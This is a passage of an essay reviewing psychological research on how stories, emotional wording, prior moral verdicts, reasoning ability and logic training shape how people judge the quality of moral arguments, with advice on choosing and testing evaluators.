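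Kurt Braddock and James Dillard pooled experiments on stories in a 2016 meta-analysis. Reading, hearing or watching a story correlated .17 with beliefs that fit the story, .19 with attitudes, .17 with intentions and .23 with behaviour, though only five studies measured behaviour. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the correlation for attitudes means that about 61 times in 100, someone who has encountered the story will be closer to its point of view than someone who hasn't. These results do not show whether a story persuades more than an argument for the same conclusion.

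### Stories against facts and philosophical arguments

*Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts* (Kubin and colleagues, 2021) reports 15 studies on subjects such as guns and abortion. People respected opponents more when those opponents supported their moral beliefs with personal experiences than when they used facts. Experiences of harm increased respect most, apparently because anyone can see that it is rational to want to avoid harm. In moral disagreements, people also doubted experiences less than facts.

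If a woman says she supports gun control because a gunman shot her brother, a gun owner can see why she believes it, and would be cruel to question it. If she cites homicide rates, he can ask where the figures come from, even though they are much better evidence about whether a new law would save lives. The experiments mainly measured respect for the person, which helps keep a conversation civil but is a poor guide to the quality of the argument.

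Eric Schwitzgebel, Christopher McVey and Joshua May compared stories with philosophical arguments more directly in four experiments on charitable giving. Some participants read a story about a child whose life had improved because of donations, some read philosophical arguments for giving, some read both, and some read an unrelated text or a plain description of charities. In three of the experiments, participants had a 10 per cent chance of winning $10 and could promise part of it to charity. People who read the story, with or without the arguments, gave about $1 more on average than those who read neither. The arguments alone did not appear to raise donations.

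The arguments may still have been good, since a reader can agree that she ought to give and still keep the money. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman later ran a contest to find a philosophical argument that raises donations, and the winning entry, by Matthew Lindauer and Peter Singer, did increase giving. It described children who gradually go blind from an eye infection that is cheap to treat, and asked readers what they would pay to save their own child's sight. The vivid detail is part of the reasoning here, because the reader has to explain why a stranger's child should matter so much less than her own.

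### Emotional wording added to fallacies

In the charity experiments, the emotional content was at least relevant to the conclusion. Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, studied what happens when language models add emotion to arguments that are already bad. They took 200 short arguments with one of five fallacies, such as generalising from too few cases, attacking the person or arguing in a circle. Four language models then wrote 800 emotional versions, using three methods:

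- adding a personal anecdote
- adding a sentence that paints a scene
- putting loaded words into the argument itself

For example, one argument was that ferrets must make wonderful pets because more and more people keep them. A model added a sentence about the joy of watching them dart around the room. In another argument, "People who don't like K-pop are racist" became "People who hate K-pop are racist".

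Three native English speakers with some higher education, who had first taken a short quiz on fallacies, judged each argument. They chose one of the five fallacies or "none", and rated how convincing the argument was.

| | Original arguments | Emotional versions |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments that people called fallacious | 91% | 86% |
| F1 for naming the fallacy | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Convincingness, in standard deviations from the average | −0.03 | 0.01 |

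F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often people were right when they named a particular fallacy with what share of the arguments containing that fallacy they caught. In relative terms, F1 fell by about 14.5 per cent and yes-or-no detection by 5.5 per cent.

Part of the fall in F1 may come from the rewriting. Chen and colleagues checked a sample of 200 emotional versions beforehand and found the original fallacy in only 89 per cent. They then dropped the worst-performing method and models, but some of the remaining versions probably contained a different mistake. A reader who correctly named that mistake would have been marked wrong.

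The study also contained no sound arguments, so the results can't show whether emotional wording made people worse at spotting flaws or only more lenient. A shift of about a quarter of a standard deviation in people's threshold for calling an argument flawed would be enough to explain the drop from 91 to 86 per cent.

The emotional versions were hardly more convincing, probably because the arguments were so poor. The average rating was 1.67 out of 5, and 59 per cent of ratings were the lowest possible. But when people saw no fallacy, they rated an argument about 0.9 standard deviations above average. Emotional wording could therefore matter more in a long moral essay, where a flaw is easier to miss than in a textbook example.

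Anecdotes and loaded words lowered F1 the most, to about 0.47 on average, compared with 0.51 for added scenes. In general, the more words a model added, the less F1 fell. Chen and colleagues suggest that an added scene leaves the original argument intact for readers to inspect, whereas loaded words spread through the argument and make its mistake harder to pick out.

People also reported which emotion they felt most strongly, if any. Their F1 was 0.28 for arguments that frightened them and 0.34 for ones that saddened them, compared with 0.44 when they felt no emotion and 0.53 when they felt enjoyment. Fear may make people reason worse, or readers who miss the fallacy in an argument about a deadly disease may be more frightened by it.

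### What a single case can support

Emotion in an argument isn't a flaw in itself. Chen and colleagues point out that fear is justified when the house is burning. An evaluator who removed every distressing detail from an argument against testing mascara on rabbits would remove the rabbits' suffering, which is the main reason for the conclusion.

A vivid case is most useful against a rule that allows no exceptions. Someone who believes doctors must never help a patient die might read about a man in agony that no drug can relieve, who asks his doctor to help him die. If the reader decides that the doctor may do so, the reader has to give up the rule as first stated.

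The same story does not show that doctors should help any patient who asks. Another writer could describe an elderly woman who asks to die because her children want her house. Each story counts against one extreme rule, and both are compatible with a law that allows assisted dying under strict conditions. To decide on those conditions, the reader needs to know how well they would protect people like the woman and how often they would fail people like the man.

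A story about relatives pressuring a patient to choose an assisted death is almost no evidence of how common such pressure is. Suppose a country has 10,000 assisted deaths a year. A writer looking for an example would have 100 to choose from if relatives put pressure on the patient in 1% of cases, and 1,000 if they did so in 10%. She would find a heartbreaking one either way, so the story should not change the reader's estimate.

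Whether a story has to be true depends on its purpose. The man in agony can be fictional and still count against the rule, because the rule covers every possible patient. But a story offered as evidence that something happens has to be real. Chen and colleagues' models wrote an anecdote in which the narrator and some friends explored a haunted hotel and captured evidence of ghosts. No such trip took place, so the anecdote is a false factual premise, and an evaluator can mark it down without deciding whether ghosts exist.

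## When the moral verdict comes first

Framing and stories can sway a reader who hasn't made up her mind. But on questions such as abortion or eating meat, many readers reached a verdict long before they opened the essay, and whether they agree with its conclusion affects how good they think its reasons are.

### Verdicts that people can't defend

In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that moral judgements usually begin as intuitions, which are quick, automatic reactions of approval or disapproval. People reason afterwards if someone asks them for a justification, and they then behave like a lawyer building a case rather than a judge looking for the truth. For example, people who think life begins at conception generally oppose abortion. The belief may cause the opposition, but Haidt points out that a gut feeling against abortion could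 equally cause the belief.

He makes this claim about how people judge, not how they should, and he says only that reasoning is rarely the direct cause of their judgments. He also thinks people can influence each other by arguing, because one person's reasons can trigger a new intuition in someone else.

Haidt's best-known evidence comes from a story about an adult brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who sleep together once while travelling. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Haidt and two colleagues asked students whether this was OK, and an interviewer challenged the reasons of those who said no. The share who said it was OK rose from 20 per cent at first to 32 per cent by the end. Many of the others ran out of reasons and said they just knew it was wrong, which Haidt and his colleagues called moral dumbfounding.

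### Did they have reasons after all?

*The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) notes that only 31 students took part in those interviews. Royzman and his colleagues also suspected that the students had never believed the story, so they asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of it were, from 0 to 100. The claim that the siblings' relationship would not suffer averaged 25, and the claim that nobody would suffer bad consequences averaged 20. Someone who doesn't believe that an act was harmless has an ordinary reason to condemn it.

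Royzman and colleagues then ran similar interviews with 28 other students, of whom 21 condemned the act. The interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur, and none of the 19 who heard this changed their verdict. The average number of reasons they gave fell from 2.0 to 0.3, and 15 of the 21 chose the option that they had no strong reason. Yet none of the 21 believed the act would have no bad consequences. When the researchers pointed out the inconsistency, most said they had felt pressed to drop their reasons or had thought they were supposed to assume no harm.

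In a final study of 53 students, the researchers looked for people who had no reason to object. Only 14 believed both that the act in the story was harmless and that breaking a moral norm is acceptable when nobody is harmed. Four of them had condemned the siblings, and after interviews only one still held a verdict that he could not reconcile with his other answers.

Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, suggest a reason for condemning the act that applies even if no harm occurred. People blame a drunk driver who gets home safely because he could have killed someone, and they may blame Julie and Mark for taking a similar risk. To test this, the researchers changed the siblings to first cousins. Some participants read about three ways the act could have caused harm, and others read about three irrelevant ways the trip could have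 gone differently. Those who read about the risks rated the act's wrongness 5.04 out of 7, compared with 4.57 for the others. For a story about a laboratory assistant who eats flesh from a donated body, the ratings were 6.46 and 6.11.

These differences, about a quarter of a standard deviation, show that risk influences the verdict but not that risk explains most of it. In another of their experiments, condemnation correlated more strongly with people's disgust at the cousins (.80) than with perceived risk (.61).

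McHugh, McGann and colleagues at the University of Limerick replied in *Reasons or Rationalisations* that agreeing with a reason is different from being guided by it. In their example, Pat turns down a swim because getting changed and dried is too much effort. His friend John then remembers that a surfing competition will make the beach crowded, and Pat says, "Yeah exactly!" Pat agrees with this reason, but he had already decided without it.

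The Limerick group therefore asked people to explain their verdict on the siblings in their own words before showing them any counterarguments. Later, participants could say that the act was fine, that it was wrong and they had a reason, or that it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. The table shows how many chose the last answer for each way of choosing whom to count.

| Participants counted | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
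|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20 of 110 | 21 of 111 | 88 of 502 |
| Only those who endorsed neither a harm-based reason nor a norm-based one | 0 of 14 | 2 of 20 | 9 of 84 |
| Everyone except those who both endorsed such a reason and had mentioned it themselves | 8 of 52 | 9 of 61 | 52 of 294 |

The middle row uses Royzman and colleagues' rule. In the first study, it excluded 12 of the 22 people who saw nothing wrong with the act, because they had a reason to condemn it. Those 12 clearly weren't guided by that reason, which supports the Limerick group's point. But the Limerick group's own rule may be too strict, because people can be guided by a reason they can't put into words. Dumbfounding therefore seems to exist, but even on the more generous count it affected only about one person in six, and the story was an unusual one designed to produce it.

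People's verdicts hardly changed, whether or not they could defend them. In the Limerick group's largest study, 379 of 502 participants called the act wrong at first, and 357 still did after reading counterarguments. Some of them had good reason to keep their verdict, because a counterargument that assumes the act was harmless does not answer someone who doubts that it was.

### Rating reasons after choosing a side

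Most moral disagreements involve no taboo, and both sides have reasons. Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, asked people to choose between two options in moral dilemmas. Participants then read reasons for their choice, for the other option, or for both, and chose again.

People who read only opposing reasons changed their minds more often than people who read only supporting ones, but the difference was consistently small. Whatever they read, participants were more likely to keep their decision than to change it. A participant's first choice predicted her final choice much better than the reasons she had read did. Participants also rated the reasons for their own choice more highly than the reasons against it. According to the 2019 article by Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong, this made them more confident in their first decision.

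Participants' values could explain both their choices and the higher ratings. A woman who values honesty above kindness will choose to tell a painful truth, and will also rate "lying is disrespectful" as a better reason than "the truth will hurt him". In that case, her choice has not distorted her ratings. But participants favoured the reasons for their own side whatever strategy they said they had used to decide. This counts somewhat against the explanation, at least if some of them had decided by instinct.

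### When the question is only about quality

An employer could tell evaluators to ignore whether they agree with an argument and grade only its quality. A verdict can still affect the grade, as these two invented arguments about kidney sales show:

- People may sell their labour, even when the work damages their health. So people may sell their kidneys.
- People may not sell their votes. So people may not sell their kidneys.

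The argument for kidney sales compares them to selling labor, and the argument against them compares them to selling votes. Neither gives a reason to think the two kinds of sale are alike in the way that matters. An evaluator who opposes kidney sales believes the argument for them must be flawed, so she looks until she notices that a tired worker recovers but a missing kidney doesn't grow back. She already accepts the other argument's conclusion, so she has less reason to look for a flaw in it, and may not notice that a sold vote harms other citizens in a way that a sold kidney doesn't.

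Her comment on the argument for kidney sales is correct, so a supervisor who checks it will not object. Her bias is in what she failed to write about the other argument. Suppose two longer essays on kidney sales each contain five flaws, and she finds four in the essay she disagrees with and two in the other. If she starts from ten and takes off a mark for each flaw she finds, she will give them 6 and 8. Every deduction is justified, but the two-mark gap comes entirely from her opinion on kidney sales.

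With syllogisms, people's beliefs mainly affected how readily they called an argument valid. With moral arguments, their verdicts have more room to influence their ratings, because an argument's quality can also include how much a consideration matters. If an evaluator has to decide whether a poor person's need for money is a weighty reason to allow kidney sales, she can hardly answer without using her own opinion of kidney sales, which she was told to ignore. She may sincerely report that she judged only the reasoning, just as Pat sincerely agreed about the crowded beach.

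A supervisor can test for this with pairs of arguments that share a flaw but support opposite sides, like the ones about the minimum wage and income tax. Higher grades for an evaluator's own side are weaker evidence, because her side may have the better arguments. An evaluator can also test herself by asking whether she would accept the same step in an argument for a conclusion she rejects.

### Time to think about a strong argument

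If quick reactions produce the verdict, a reader who has time to think might pay more attention to the argument. Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) tested this in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, using a story about consensual sex between adult siblings. Participants read either a strong or a weak argument that the act was acceptable, then judged the act either at once or after time to think. The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one only when they had time to think. The elaboration likelihood model would predict this result, which suggested that reasons can influence even a verdict that people reach through disgust.

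Herec, Sýkora and colleagues (2022), in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, ran two preregistered replications of the experiment with Czech students. Some students had two minutes to think about the argument and others had none. In the first replication, with 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor the time to think affected their judgements. In the second, with 717, strong arguments were slightly more persuasive than weak ones, but time to think did not increase the difference. Herec and colleagues conclude that the original effect either doesn't exist or depends on the setting or the participants. Both samples were considerably larger than the original one, so their results deserve more weight.

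Even a careful reader might have been right to resist the strong argument. Kumar and May describe it in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress* as an evolutionary argument meant to discredit people's automatic aversion to incest. Such an argument might be that the aversion evolved because relatives have less healthy children together, so it is no guide when pregnancy is impossible. That gives readers a reason to distrust their disgust, but it doesn't address the objection that the act could damage a family.

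In a separate experiment in Paxton and colleagues' article, participants who first solved puzzles with tempting wrong answers, like the bat-and-ball problem, gave more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas, meaning that they were readier to choose whatever had the best consequences overall. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in its atlas of replications, lists two failed replications by other teams. One tested the puzzles and found no such increase. The entry doesn't specify which experiment the other repeated. These failures concern how a reflective mood affects answers to dilemmas, so they are not further evidence about strong and weak arguments.

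### The case that moral reasoning changes minds

Kumar and May, two philosophers, think that psychologists have underestimated moral reasoning by looking for immediate effects on people who read alone. Their main example is Megan Phelps-Roper, who grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, a congregation notorious for picketing soldiers' funerals. She left in 2012 after arguing for a long time with people on Twitter who pointed out inconsistencies in her beliefs. She says she might never have changed her mind without their arguments, but that she could take them in only because those people were friendly and respectful.

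Kumar and May also cite an experiment in which students in an ethics class studied an argument for either vegetarianism or charitable giving. The vegetarianism group bought slightly more meatless meals over the following weeks, and a later study replicated the result. They also mention the experiment on sibling incest but not the Czech replications, so that example adds little to their case.

Some of Kumar and May's evidence shows that people try to make their verdicts consistent. Most people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push someone in front of it to save the five. People who have first judged that pushing is wrong are more likely to say that diverting the trolley is wrong too. Other researchers call this an irrational effect of question order, while Kumar and May think people are probably treating like cases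 alike. Both could be true. Someone who sees no relevant difference between the cases has to give up one of the two verdicts to be consistent, but it could be either one, and here people seem to keep the one they reached first.

Evidence that arguments change minds also doesn't show that good arguments change more minds than bad ones. Of Kumar and May's examples, a study by Zachary Horne and his co-authors comes closest to showing this. Participants tended to agree strongly that in life-or-death situations one should always do whatever saves the most lives. They then read about a doctor who kills one patient and uses his organs to save five, and became less confident in the principle. They were responding to a good objection, since anyone who thinks the doctor acts wrongly has to accept that the principle has exceptions. When an argument relies on such a principle, an evaluator can look for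 a counterexample, even if she agrees with the conclusion.

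## Who notices weak arguments

Some readers are much better than others at telling good arguments from bad ones. Tests of ability and thinking style predict this skill moderately well, but they are worse at predicting who will judge both sides of a disagreement by the same standard.

### Separating quality from agreement

In 1997 the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West published the Argument Evaluation Test, which measures how much a person's ratings of arguments depend on the arguments' quality rather than on her own opinions. People first say how much they agree with claims about public issues. Later they read short exchanges in which a character defends a claim, a critic objects and the character replies. They then rate the strength of the reply, with instructions to assume that the stated facts are correct.

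Suppose someone wants to ban cars from the city centre because traffic pollutes the air, and a critic objects that most of the pollution comes from a factory. Pointing out that the factory closes next month would answer the objection, but calling drivers selfish would not, even if the reader dislikes cars.

Experts, mostly philosophers, rated the same replies. The test compares a person's ratings with theirs, but a simple correlation could mislead, because she may agree with the experts only where the better replies happen to support her opinions. Stanovich and West therefore estimated how much weight each person gave to quality once her opinions were taken into account:

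weight on quality = (r<sub>RQ</sub> − r<sub>RO</sub> × r<sub>QO</sub>) / (1 − r<sub>QO</sub>²)

Here r<sub>RQ</sub> is the correlation between her ratings and the experts', r<sub>RO</sub> is the correlation between her ratings and her opinions, and r<sub>QO</sub> is the correlation between the experts' ratings and her opinions.

Suppose that, for each of two readers, her ratings and her opinions both correlate .5 with the experts' ratings. The first reader rates every reply only by whether she agrees with it, so r<sub>RO</sub> is 1 and her weight on quality is 0. The second reader's ratings correlate only .25 with her opinions, so her weight on quality is .5. Adding a point to every rating would not change either weight, so the test, like d′, measures skill separately from leniency.

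The test's weakness is that it measures quality by the experts' ratings, and experts can all miss the same flaws. If most of them favour generous welfare payments, they may overrate replies that defend such payments, and a careful reader who noticed the flaws in those replies would score lower.

Stanovich and West found that people with higher scores on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, gave more weight to the quality of arguments. So did people who scored higher on a questionnaire about actively open-minded thinking, which asks how willing they are to consider evidence against their own beliefs. Even among people of similar ability, the more open-minded tended to give more weight to quality.

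People who do well on the test also tend to do well on other reasoning tasks. Stanovich and West found correlations of about .25 to .40 among a set of tasks that included this test, syllogisms with misleading conclusions, and a choice between relying on a large survey of car owners or on one friend's emotional testimony. With correlations of that size, someone who is above average on one task has about a 58 to 63 percent chance of being above average on another.

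### Ability, memory and the habit of checking

Working memory is the capacity to hold information in mind while working on something else. Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, measured it in 157 students with tasks such as remembering letters while solving sums. The students also judged 16 syllogisms. They were right 88 per cent of the time when logic and belief agreed and 56 per cent when the two conflicted. Students with better working memory were more accurate overall, but belief misled them as much as it did the others. A second experiment with 122 students had the same result.

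Each student judged only four syllogisms of each kind, so the experiments measured individual belief bias only roughly and could have missed a weak relationship between bias and mental capacity. Still, the students with the most mental capacity were not obviously less swayed by their beliefs.

Trippas, Pennycook and colleagues (2015), in *Better but still biased*, asked whether the habit of thinking hard matters more than the ability. At the University of Waterloo, 191 undergraduates judged 64 syllogisms and took two sets of short tests. The ability tests covered vocabulary, arithmetic and the use of proportions. The tests of thinking style used similar problems with a tempting wrong answer, including the Cognitive Reflection Test, which contains the bat-and-ball problem. In an invented example of another kind of problem, a muscular man is picked at random from 995 kindergarten teachers and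 5 boxers. He sounds like a boxer, but he is much more likely to be a teacher.

The table shows correlations from both studies. Those for Trippas and colleagues are calculated from the share of variation that each set of tests explained.

| What the tests measured | Study | Correlation with telling valid from invalid | Correlation with belief bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Robison and Unsworth | .23 and .31 | Close to zero |
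| Ability | Trippas and colleagues | .41 | −.24 |
| Thinking style | Trippas and colleagues | .40 | −.32 |

Trippas and colleagues found that ability and thinking style each helped students tell valid arguments from invalid ones. When they analyzed the two together, only thinking style still predicted who resisted belief bias. They concluded that resisting the bias depends on how much people think rather than how well they think.

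That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. The two sets of tests overlap. The bat-and-ball problem in the Cognitive Reflection Test requires some arithmetic, and Shane Frederick, who devised the test, reported a correlation of .44 between it and the SAT. The style tests also had 27 questions, while the ability tests had 19. Longer tests usually measure more precisely, and when two predictors overlap, the more precisely measured one tends to look stronger.

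Need for cognition is a weaker guide. It explained 2 per cent of the variation in the nine-site replication, which corresponds to a correlation of about .14. Trippas and colleagues prefer to measure thinking style with problems rather than questionnaires, partly because questionnaires have predicted performance on reasoning tasks less well. People who sincerely say they love difficult problems may still give the intuitive but wrong answer of "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem.

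### Better discrimination and a steadier criterion

Trippas and colleagues also split the students at the median thinking-style score and reported how often each half accepted each kind of argument. Those rates are enough to calculate d′ and c for each half.

| Students | Conclusion | Valid accepted | Invalid accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More reflective | Believable | 81% | 53% | 0.80 | −0.48 |
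| More reflective | Unbelievable | 75% | 31% | 1.17 | −0.09 |
| Less reflective | Believable | 86% | 69% | 0.58 | −0.79 |
| Less reflective | Unbelievable | 53% | 35% | 0.46 | +0.16 |

These figures are pooled across the students in each half, which tends to lower d′, but the pattern is clear enough. The less reflective students shifted their criterion by more than 0.9 depending on whether they believed the conclusion, compared with about 0.4 for the more reflective students, who were also better at telling valid from invalid arguments.

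But the reflective students' sensitivity was clearly higher when they doubted the conclusion than when they didn't (1.17 against 0.80), whereas the less reflective students did about equally badly either way. Reflective students seem to look hardest for mistakes when they dislike an argument's conclusion. This takes time, which would explain why *The SDT model of belief bias* (Trippas, Handley and Verde, 2013) found no effect of belief on accuracy under time pressure.

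More reflective people therefore judge arguments better, but their mistakes are concentrated among arguments they agree with. The more reflective students still accepted 53 per cent of the invalid arguments whose conclusions they believed.

### Sentences that only sound profound

Readers also differ in how easily vague language impresses them. Gordon Pennycook and his co-authors (2015) had students rate the profundity of computer-generated spiritual sentences. The students who found the sentences most profound scored lower on the Cognitive Reflection Test and on tests of verbal ability, and they were more likely to believe in the paranormal.

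To check whether the receptive people were just generous raters, Pennycook and his co-authors added motivational sayings with a clear meaning, such as that a river cuts through rock by persistence rather than power. They subtracted each person's average rating of the nonsense from their average rating of the sayings. People who did better on the reflection problems tended to have a larger difference, so they didn't rate the nonsense low simply because they rated everything low.

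The gap is calculated by subtracting raw ratings, so it has the same weakness as the older belief bias indices. Someone who gives nearly everything a 5 can't show a large gap even if she notices that the sentences differ in quality. The sentences also contain no reasoning, so a person who recognizes "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" as nonsense may still overlook an invalid step in an argument written in plain English.

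### Fairness to the other side

Myside bias is the tendency to favour arguments and evidence for one's own side. It is closely related to belief bias in syllogisms, but researchers usually study myside bias using real controversies and often don't tell participants to set their opinions aside.

Recent studies suggest that this bias is strong. In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, participants stated their beliefs about eight claims and then rated arguments like those people post on social media. Some arguments gave evidence that strongly supported the conclusion, and others were flawed. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that in three such experiments, participants' beliefs mattered more to their ratings than the quality of the arguments did. *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument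 Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne et al., 2026) reports that 840 British adults rated identical arguments about immigration differently depending on their attitude to immigrants.

FORRT's *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role* describes a follow-up by members of the same team, in which people again preferred arguments that fit their beliefs. But they also noticed differences in quality, rating inconsistent arguments below good ones and appeals to authority even lower.

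It is less clear whether belief made participants worse at telling good arguments from bad ones. In *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, Deans-Browne and Singmann (2023) found that the answer depended on the statistical model. When they turned the ratings into yes-or-no verdicts and used signal detection theory, they unexpectedly found that participants with stronger beliefs were better at telling the arguments apart. People with strong beliefs may know more about the issue, or the result may come from the model.

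Intelligence does little to reduce myside bias. Stanovich and West asked students to rate arguments about abortion that experts had judged to be about equally good. The students preferred arguments for their own side, and this preference was just as strong among those with higher ability scores.

In another of their experiments, some American students read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in the other car in a crash, and 78 per cent of them thought the United States should ban it. Other students read the same figure about the Ford Explorer, an American car, and only 51 per cent thought Germany should ban it. The gap between the two versions was the same size for students above and below the median ability score.

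These results seem to conflict with those on syllogisms, where Trippas and colleagues found less belief bias among abler students. Stanovich and his co-authors attribute the difference to the instructions. In syllogism experiments, researchers tell people to ignore whether the conclusion is true, and abler people are better at doing so once they know they should. In the abortion and car experiments, nobody told them to, and abler people were no more likely to think of it themselves. This explains most of the evidence, but not Robison and Unsworth's results, because their instructions were explicit and students with better working memory showed as much belief bias as other students.

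All these experiments used university students, who vary less in ability than the general population, so some of the correlations may be too low. Even so, an employer can't assume that a clever evaluator will be fair.

Some researchers suspect that cleverness makes partisans more biased, because they can think of more ways to dismiss unwelcome evidence. They rely mainly on American surveys, in which political opponents disagree most when they are the most intellectually sophisticated. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased*, argue that the experiments behind this idea have several limitations. A simpler explanation for the survey result may be that sophisticated people on each side follow politics more closely, but through different sources, and so start from different information.

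Open-mindedness may help people notice weak arguments where ability doesn't. PsyPost's *Actively open minded thinking protects against political extremism better than liberal ideology* reports a study in which open-minded people were better at telling real historical conspiracies from invented ones, and were less prone to either extreme trust in government or extreme suspicion of it. But recognising a real conspiracy depends partly on knowing history, so this is only indirect evidence that open-minded people judge arguments more fairly.

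### Philosophers and the order of the cases

Moral philosophers may be good judges of moral arguments because they have practised on them for years. An earlier study found that philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments and evidence much better than schoolteachers and other comparison groups. Professional philosophers have also done better on the Cognitive Reflection Test. These findings don't show whether philosophy improved their reasoning or attracted people who already reasoned well.

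Philosophers' verdicts on particular cases are less impressive. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order in which moral dilemmas appeared had about as much effect on philosophers' verdicts as on other people's. The order also influenced which general principles the philosophers accepted afterwards.

In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for philosophers who resist the effect. For *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they questioned 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged two versions of the runaway trolley case, one in which the vehicle is diverted towards one person and one in which someone is pushed or dropped through a trapdoor into its path.

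Participants rated the diversion 3.2 on average when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Twenty-four per cent gave diverting and pushing the same rating when the diversion came first, compared with 45 per cent when pushing came first. Philosophers shifted about as much as the other participants.

Specialising in ethics didn't help either. Among philosophy professors who specialised in it, 26 per cent rated both cases the same when they saw the diversion first, and 56 per cent did when they saw it second. There were only 99 of them, so the true shift may be smaller, but nothing suggests that specialists were immune. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the problem were just as easily influenced by the order.

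Wording also affected people's choices. In one problem, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one in four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. Among philosophers, 32 per cent chose the gamble when the problem described the outcomes as people saved, and 79 per cent did when it described the same outcomes as people dying. Among non-philosophers, the figures were 43 and 83 per cent.

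Half the participants were told to think about arguments on both sides and about other ways of describing the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took up to twice as long as the rest, but neither effect became smaller.

*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a later guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that other studies have since confirmed that the order of cases affects philosophers' verdicts. A related finding has held up less well. In 2012, the order influenced whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, the principle that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. In 2015, about 60 per cent accepted it whichever case came first.

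These experiments tested verdicts on cases, and a philosopher whose verdicts shift may still be excellent at spotting an invalid step. Judging an argument that uses a case as a premise takes both skills. Suppose an essay says, "You wouldn't push a man off a bridge to save five, so you shouldn't divert a train to save five either." A philosopher will probably notice that the cases may differ in a relevant way. But because the bridge case came first, the diversion already looks worse to her.

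### Choosing evaluators

An employer could screen applicants with a reasoning test, but the gain would be modest. The tests correlated .40 with sensitivity to syllogisms. If the correlation is the same for moral arguments and the employer hires the top fifth of scorers, the average person hired will be about as sensitive to moral arguments as someone at the 71st percentile of all applicants. The correlation may well be lower, since nobody in these studies measured d′ on moral arguments.

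Having applicants judge a set of moral arguments, some with planted flaws, would be more direct, but the set has to be large. With 20 good and 20 flawed arguments, an applicant whose true d′ is 1 will score between about 0.6 and 1.4 two times in three, so luck can easily put her above a better applicant. With 100 of each, that two-thirds range narrows to between about 0.8 and 1.2.

The set should also contain equal numbers of flawed arguments for each side of every issue, because an applicant's average d′ can hide a large difference in how well she judges arguments for each side. An applicant who accepts 20 per cent of the flawed arguments against her own view and 60 per cent of those in its favour accepts as many flawed arguments overall as one who accepts 40 per cent of both. The first applicant will be good at reviewing her opponents' essays and bad at reviewing her allies'. The employer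 could hire both and assign the first mostly to essays whose conclusions she rejects, as long as someone checks that she isn't also rejecting good arguments for those conclusions.

Philosophers are a sensible choice for checking whether a conclusion follows, but one philosopher's reaction to a case should not be treated as the correct answer. If an essay depends on several cases, the organisation can show them to different evaluators in different orders before anyone reads the essay. A verdict that changes with the order is a weak premise, and an essay that relies on it should get less credit than its author's confidence suggests.

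## Whether training in logic and critical thinking helps

An organisation that can't find enough good evaluators can try to train the ones it has. A course may raise their d′, which measures how well they tell sound arguments from unsound ones, or it may only make them more suspicious of every argument. Even a real gain is of little use if it fades within weeks, or if it doesn't carry over to new subjects and to arguments for conclusions they like.

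### Courses in logic

Logic courses teach which forms of argument are valid, often with letters in place of content. In 1986 Patricia Cheng and her co-authors found that a semester of logic did not improve how students reasoned about "if". Their test was a puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". In the doctoral thesis *Debiasing Reasoning* (Lancaster University, 2015), Crane takes their work to show that people need both abstract principles and practice on examples, and that neither helps alone.

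Attridge, Aberdein and Inglis (2016), in *Does studying logic improve logical reasoning?*, point out that critics have since questioned whether such a puzzle measures reasoning. They gave students on a formal logic course a more sophisticated, abstract test. Only students who had studied logic before improved. Attridge and her co-authors conclude that people can learn to think logically with enough exposure. But students who choose to study more logic may have been better at learning it to begin with. Because the content was abstract, the test also couldn't show whether the students would reason as well about conclusions they believed.

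Studying mathematics seems to change reasoning too, though not simply for the better. Attridge and Inglis (2013), in *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills*, followed students who had chosen to continue with mathematics or with English literature. The mathematics students changed how they reasoned about "if", although nobody had taught them the logic of it. They moved towards a reading on which "if an act harms nobody, it is permissible" says nothing at all about acts that do harm somebody. Two invented arguments show what this reading does:

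- If an act harms nobody, it is permissible. This act harms somebody. So it is not permissible.
- If an act harms nobody, it is permissible. This act is not permissible. So it harms somebody.

The argument that ends "so it is not permissible" is invalid, because a harmful act could be permissible for another reason, such as self-defence. A reader who follows the mathematics students' reading will rightly reject it, but unless she thinks a step further, she will also reject the other argument, which is valid. Studying mathematics may therefore protect people from some bad arguments partly by making them reject more arguments in general.

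### Instructions, feedback and diagrams

In the early 1990s, researchers reported that detailed instructions about what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily could reduce belief bias. Evan Heit and Caren Rotello repeated one of those experiments in 2014 and analysed it with signal detection theory. The instructions changed people's criterion (how readily they called an argument valid) but not their sensitivity (how well they distinguished valid arguments from invalid ones). Crane then tested three kinds of training with the same method.

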